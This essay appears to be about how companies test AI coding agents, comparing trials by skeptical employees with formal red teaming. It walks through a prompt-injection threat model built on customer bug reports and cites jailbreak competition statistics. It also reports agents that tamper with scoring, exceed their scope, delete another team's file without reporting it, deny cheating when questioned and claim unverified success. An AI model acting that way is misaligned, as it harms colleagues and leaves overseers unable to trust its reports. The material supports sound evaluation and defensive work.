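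The downtime figure is the most impressive. Deployments doubled over the same 11 months, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This is good evidence that the company did not simply trade reliability for speed. However, the drop could partly reflect smaller changes that each carry less risk, and downtime doesn't capture faults that corrupt data without taking the service down. The evidence on code quality is weaker. Curran said in a reply that the measure tracks whether changes make the code more or less complex, and he did not expect the five-week improvement to continue without interruption.

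Merged changes are also an imperfect measure of useful work, as Curran acknowledges, because a team can split one change into three. Individual results also varied widely around the average. The top 5% of contributors merged more than six times as many changes as the median contributor, while some people's output stayed about the same.

A better comparison would follow individual developers, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) does at an unnamed software company that had a similar target to double output. It tracks the merged changes of 802 developers, comparing those who began using AI, before and after they started, with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. This can estimate how AI affects output, but isolating the mandate's effect would also require similar developers who had the tools but no target.

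Intercom's results don't show whether its engineers trust agents or judge them well. Because the target is 95%, the 93.6% figure could reflect compliance as well as conviction. The 19.2% figure is closer to measuring reliance, since those changes went live without human review, but it reflects company policy rather than each engineer's judgment.

Intercom's policy is fairly cautious. The company began with low-risk work such as small bug fixes, and 86% of the automatically approved changes were 20 lines or shorter. This matches reliance to the kind of task, as calibrated trust requires. Judging whether the match is right would require comparing how often these changes later proved faulty with how often similar changes approved by a person did. Intercom would also need that comparison before raising the share above 50%, its next goal.

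### Requiring a test but not adoption

Management could require employees to test an agent but leave them free to reject it. This would give people direct experience and make them revisit old opinions, which are the main benefits of a usage mandate. It would not reward them for using the agent on work it does badly.

At the two engineers' company, everyone who reviews code could spend five hours a quarter on ten finished tickets, drawn at random. For each ticket, they would predict whether the agent will succeed, review its attempt, and then see the known result. Only 4% of tickets are database changes, so about two thirds of these samples would contain none. Each person should therefore also get two database changes as a separate exercise. Afterward, they would decide with their team which kinds of work to give the agent.

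People can game this requirement too, by entering the same prediction every time and skimming the attempts. The medical-device company's experience suggests keeping the number of tasks small, reading some of what people write, and changing the rules if the answers look careless. Tying pay to how well the agent performs would be a mistake, since it would give enthusiasts and skeptics a reason to score it dishonestly. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes rewarding employees for verified results and penalizing defective work. In its simulation, this greatly reduced token costs and slightly improved performance compared with rewarding token use. Real employees may find ways around the verification that simulated ones did not.

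Skeptics must also be truly free to reject the agent. If a manager has already promised executives that 80% of code will come from an agent, employees, including the skeptics, will rightly see the test as a formality. The manager can make this freedom credible by writing down beforehand which results would rule out using the agent for a kind of work. Pointing to companies that tested tools and adopted none, as WeTravel did with AI code reviewers, also helps.

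Some people will still object to using an agent at all, even for a test. Pearson's *A guild, not a mandate* describes how Superhuman relied on a voluntary group of skeptical senior engineers and more adaptable junior ones, who tried tools and told other teams what worked. A company could require each team to run a test but let its members choose who runs it. Fewer people would then see the agent fail, but those who ran the test would be more likely to take it seriously.

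## How it compares with formal red teaming

In formal red teaming, assigned testers attack a system to find harms or security flaws. The practice began in military planning, where a team played the enemy to find the weak points in a strategy, and spread to cybersecurity, business and then AI. A red team looks for different problems than skeptics do, so a company that has commissioned one may still need skeptics to test the agent.

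### From scope to fixes

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who work on red teaming generative AI. In the work the interviewees described, testers typically suggest what could go wrong, plan how to test it, attack the system and then propose fixes.

The two engineers' company could commission a red-team exercise on its coding agent. Suppose the agent reads customers' bug reports and can open the customer database. The company first sets the scope, which covers the version of the agent, the systems the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. It then writes a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might attack, what they want and where the system is weak. Here the attacker might be a customer who wants other customers' data and whose only access is submitting bug reports.

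The red team ranks possible attacks by how likely they are to work and how much damage they would do, then tries the most serious ones on a copy of the system. It records every attempt so that others can reproduce the successful ones. It then reports each weakness with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The defenders, often called the blue team, make the changes, and the red team attacks again to see whether the changes work.

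Real exercises are often less orderly. In several of the organizations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people attacked the system and worked on its defenses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and the human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some instructions listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others did not define harm at all. Two tests of the same system for the same kind of harm can therefore differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

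### Attacks and ordinary work

A red team tries to find out what harm someone can make a system cause, while skeptics look for where it fails in ordinary work and which colleagues need to know about those failures.

| | Formal red teaming | Testing by skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expose harms and security flaws so that developers can fix them | Find failures in everyday work so that colleagues know what to check |
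| Testers | Security specialists, subject experts or recruited members of the public | Employees who doubt the agent and know the work |
| Independence | Ideally separate from the system's developers, though often their colleagues or contractors | Usually separate from the vendor, but with a possible stake in the result |
| Target | A model or product, its safeguards and the systems it can reach | The agent as colleagues would use it, on the company's own tasks |
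| Typical findings | The agent reveals private data or gives dangerous advice | The agent writes a faulty script or reports success without a proper test |
| Output | A report of weaknesses and proposed fixes | A failure record, with failure rates if the testers also drew a random sample |
| Audience | Developers, security staff and sometimes regulators | Colleagues who will accept, check or refuse the agent's work |

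An agent can do well in red teaming and badly in skeptics' tests, or the reverse. A coding agent might resist every attempt to extract customers' data but still write database scripts that break. Red teams, like skeptics searching for failures, choose cases likely to make the agent fail, so their success rate doesn't measure how often it fails on everyday tickets.

When a red team finds a security flaw, developers can often fix it without telling users, and may prefer to keep it quiet until they have. Skeptics' findings do little good unless colleagues hear about them. A company that buys an agent usually can't retrain the model, so it has to change which tasks it gives the agent and how people check the results.

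Red teamers also don't have to doubt the system. Like devil's advocates, they criticize because that is their job.

The two methods overlap when an agent does serious harm without an attacker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labeled 17% of the reports as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorized access, and rated 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares are not failure rates. But the reports suggest that skeptics doing ordinary tasks will sometimes find problems the security team should handle, so they should know whom to tell.

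### How instructions affect what testers find

Feffer and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a red team's instructions changes its results. They took five sets of instructions that companies, a university and a government institute had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set to name one of three types of harm (to people's autonomy, physical safety or psychological well-being) at one of three levels of detail. For example, the broadest version for physical safety named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named a particular way of causing death.

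This produced 45 versions of the instructions. The same AI model used each version to generate 100 attacks on each of five target models, for a total of 22,500. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. After the researchers removed faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
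| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, where 22.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 20.7% under broad instructions. Broad instructions worked best for the other two types of harm. On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model did (1.31). If a red team finds few harms of some type, its instructions may therefore be part of the reason.

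The attackers were AI models, which can be very sensitive to wording, so people might respond differently. The main patterns held when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker or the target. But the researchers controlled only the type of harm and the level of detail, so the effects of examples and definitions come from comparing five sets of instructions that also differed in other ways. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different problems they exposed, and examples could raise the success rate by producing many versions of one successful attack.

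The most useful lesson for skeptics is that the instructions testers get limit what a trial can find. If a manager asks the two engineers whether the agent writes secure code, a favorable answer doesn't show how it handles vague tickets or whether it falsely reports success. The engineers could spend the first week on an open question, such as "where does this agent fail on our work?", which may turn up problems no one expected, and the second week on a list of known failure types.

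This study isn't a good reason for the engineers to leave out definitions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may lead an AI model to refuse, which isn't a concern with human testers.

Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing a red team's instructions, or at least a description of them, with its results. The engineers can do the same by copying their brief into the failure record. When they retest the agent after an update, they should use the same brief first, because a new one could change the number of failures even if the agent hadn't changed. Both engineers should also work from the same brief if they plan to compare their lists to estimate how many types of failure remain.

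### Resistance, inertia and minimum compliance

Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest that the organization around a red team can limit what it finds as much as the team's skill does. Most of the interviewees were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. They included contractors, university researchers and technology company employees.

Red teaming often began late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release, when a serious finding could require expensive changes and delay the release. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another exercise, testers of a weather prediction system found that they could pause the sensors connected to it. The flaw was in the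 system's basic design, and the defenders couldn't fix it. Leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

The testers also tended to have little power. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Ren and colleagues use the term organizational inertia for cases in which a red team finds little because its working environment discourages a thorough search. One interviewee said that red teamers who knew how developers had trained a model looked for flaws in the places the developers had already defended. Another recalled a manager telling the team not to reuse published attacks, on the assumption that engineers had already fixed those weaknesses. That instruction encourages new ideas, but it also means nobody checks whether the old fixes work.

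A third problem, which Ren and colleagues call mediocracy, is doing only enough to satisfy regulators. One outside expert tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least".

Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the study mostly gives the testers' side of these disputes. It also excluded two people who had tested AI in textile manufacturing, because their tests looked for faulty products rather than harm to users. Their work was probably closer to skeptic testing than any participant's was.

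Skeptics inside a company would probably meet some of the same obstacles. If the company bought the agent, no colleague has spent a year building it, and the team can handle many failures by keeping certain tasks for people, which costs less than redesigning a product. Resistance is then more likely to come from the executive who signed the contract or promised the savings. If the company built the agent, the skeptics are in much the same position as an internal red team.

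Skeptics' familiarity with the code could both help and limit their testing. The two engineers know which parts of the billing module cause trouble, but they may keep returning to those parts and neglect the rest. Sampling tasks at random partly corrects this because nobody chooses them. With a purchased agent, the engineers are also less likely to adopt the developers' assumptions, since they usually don't know how the vendor trained it.

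The testers' status also matters, because respected senior engineers are harder to ignore than interns. But a manager who sees the trial as a formality may give it to whoever has time, and it could then shrink to a fixed list of old tickets that the agent is known to pass.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, before changes become expensive. For a purchased agent, this means running the trial before the company signs the contract or while it can still cancel. The engineers should report to someone who didn't choose the agent, and send their record of failures directly to the colleagues who need it. Reporting this way makes it harder for one embarrassed manager to hide a bad result, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

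### How taking part affects testers

A red-team exercise can change how its testers see AI, though not always in a useful direction. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans stereotype as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make AI systems such as ChatGPT produce those stereotypes. This is participatory red teaming, in which people affected by a harm help look for it. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

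In interviews afterward, many participants said they had become more critical of AI. They were surprised at how easily the systems produced prejudiced answers, and some planned to keep more distance from AI's output. One participant, who had come to trust AI for finding research papers, said they learned from the session that it isn't always right.

That conclusion is true, but the session provided little evidence for it. Participants had deliberately provoked stereotypes from the AI, which reveals almost nothing about how accurately it finds papers. Similarly, employees need to see an agent fix bugs to calibrate their trust in its bug fixes. If they instead watch a red team extract dangerous advice from it, they could start to distrust its fixes for no good reason.

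The exercise made some participants warier of AI, but others became less critical and gave its words more authority. The less critical participants took the AI's stereotypes as a summary of what society secretly thinks, and some briefly wondered whether the stereotypes were true. Kim and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance and had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether anyone later used AI differently.

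The emotional strain is better documented. Distress and negative mood rose significantly during the session. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because their reactions were worrying, even though the study had screened out people at particular risk. Still, 14 participants said that 45 minutes was too short. Professional red teamers face such material for much longer, and those Ren and colleagues interviewed consistently described a lack of support from their employers.

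Broken database scripts are unlikely to upset anyone in the same way, but an engineer who worries about being replaced may find it unpleasant to spend two weeks watching an agent do parts of the job well. Although this is a guess, a manager can easily ask how the testers are doing and let them withdraw.

Kim and colleagues also recommend that organizers treat an AI's safe answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without finding something hurtful. A similar rule would suit skeptics, since crediting them only for the failures they find rewards suspicion.

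### Testing that a local team can't reproduce

Some specialist testing needs far more people and preparation than a company's own trial. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results from 17 benchmarks for 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. It also collects attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024.

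In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. So if two engineers with no experience of attacking AI fail to break an agent, they learn little about how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

These figures also show why red teams and skeptics read a small percentage differently. If each attempt has the same independent chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

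1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At a success rate of 2.8% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The model that was hardest to break in the competition failed in 0.3% of attempts, which still implies a 26% chance over 100 tries. These figures are only illustrations because they treat attempts as independent, while real attackers learn from failure and defenders can block them. But a company would be very happy with an agent that failed on 0.3% of ordinary tickets, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

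One of Gray Swan's benchmarks is closer to what skeptics test. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

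The test has only 25 scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models may be due to chance, but a gap as large as 4% to 63% is not. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in its relations with them.

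The two engineers could easily copy the storage example by putting a file on a test machine with a note that another team needs it, but they could not write a whole set of such scenarios, keep it hidden from developers and run it on dozens of models. Like other benchmarks, the tracker is most useful to them for deciding which agents to try.

Specialists also have more practice at noticing when a model cheats on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat in at least some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute counted any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action as cheating, and found that models often failed to admit to it when questioned. The engineers should read the logs of some successful attempts as well as the failures, and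 not rely on the agent's explanation of its success.

AI models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Real tickets on a copy of a company's system would plausibly arouse less suspicion than a standard test, but this is untested.

### When an organization needs both

A company should consider formal red teaming when people it doesn't trust can influence what an agent reads, and the agent can reach valuable data or do serious damage. A coding agent that reads customers' bug reports and can open the customer database meets both conditions. The company also needs people who know the work to test the agent if employees will rely on what it produces. A skeptics' trial may be enough for an agent that drafts internal reports on an isolated machine, with a person reviewing every draft.

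An agent can also need red teaming when there is no outside attacker. An employee might misuse it, or a hospital's agent might give dangerous advice to a patient who asks an innocent question. Clinicians who doubt the hospital's agent could be valuable on the red team because they know which mistakes would hurt people.

If the company needs both, the skeptics can usually go first. Their trial may show that the agent isn't worth adopting, in which case the company doesn't have to pay for a red team. If the trial shows instead that the agent should handle only certain tasks, the company can remove the permissions those tasks don't require and ask the red team to attack the setup that colleagues will actually use. But if the trial needs access to live systems, security testing has to come first.

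A small company that can't afford a full red-teaming exercise can start with published results and strict limits on what the agent can access. It could then pay a specialist to examine only the most dangerous connection, such as the one between customers' messages and the database.

Security fixes can also make an agent worse at its work. If the company blocks the agent's internet access because of the red team's findings, the agent may lose access to documentation it used during the skeptics' trial. The two engineers would then have to rerun their random sample.
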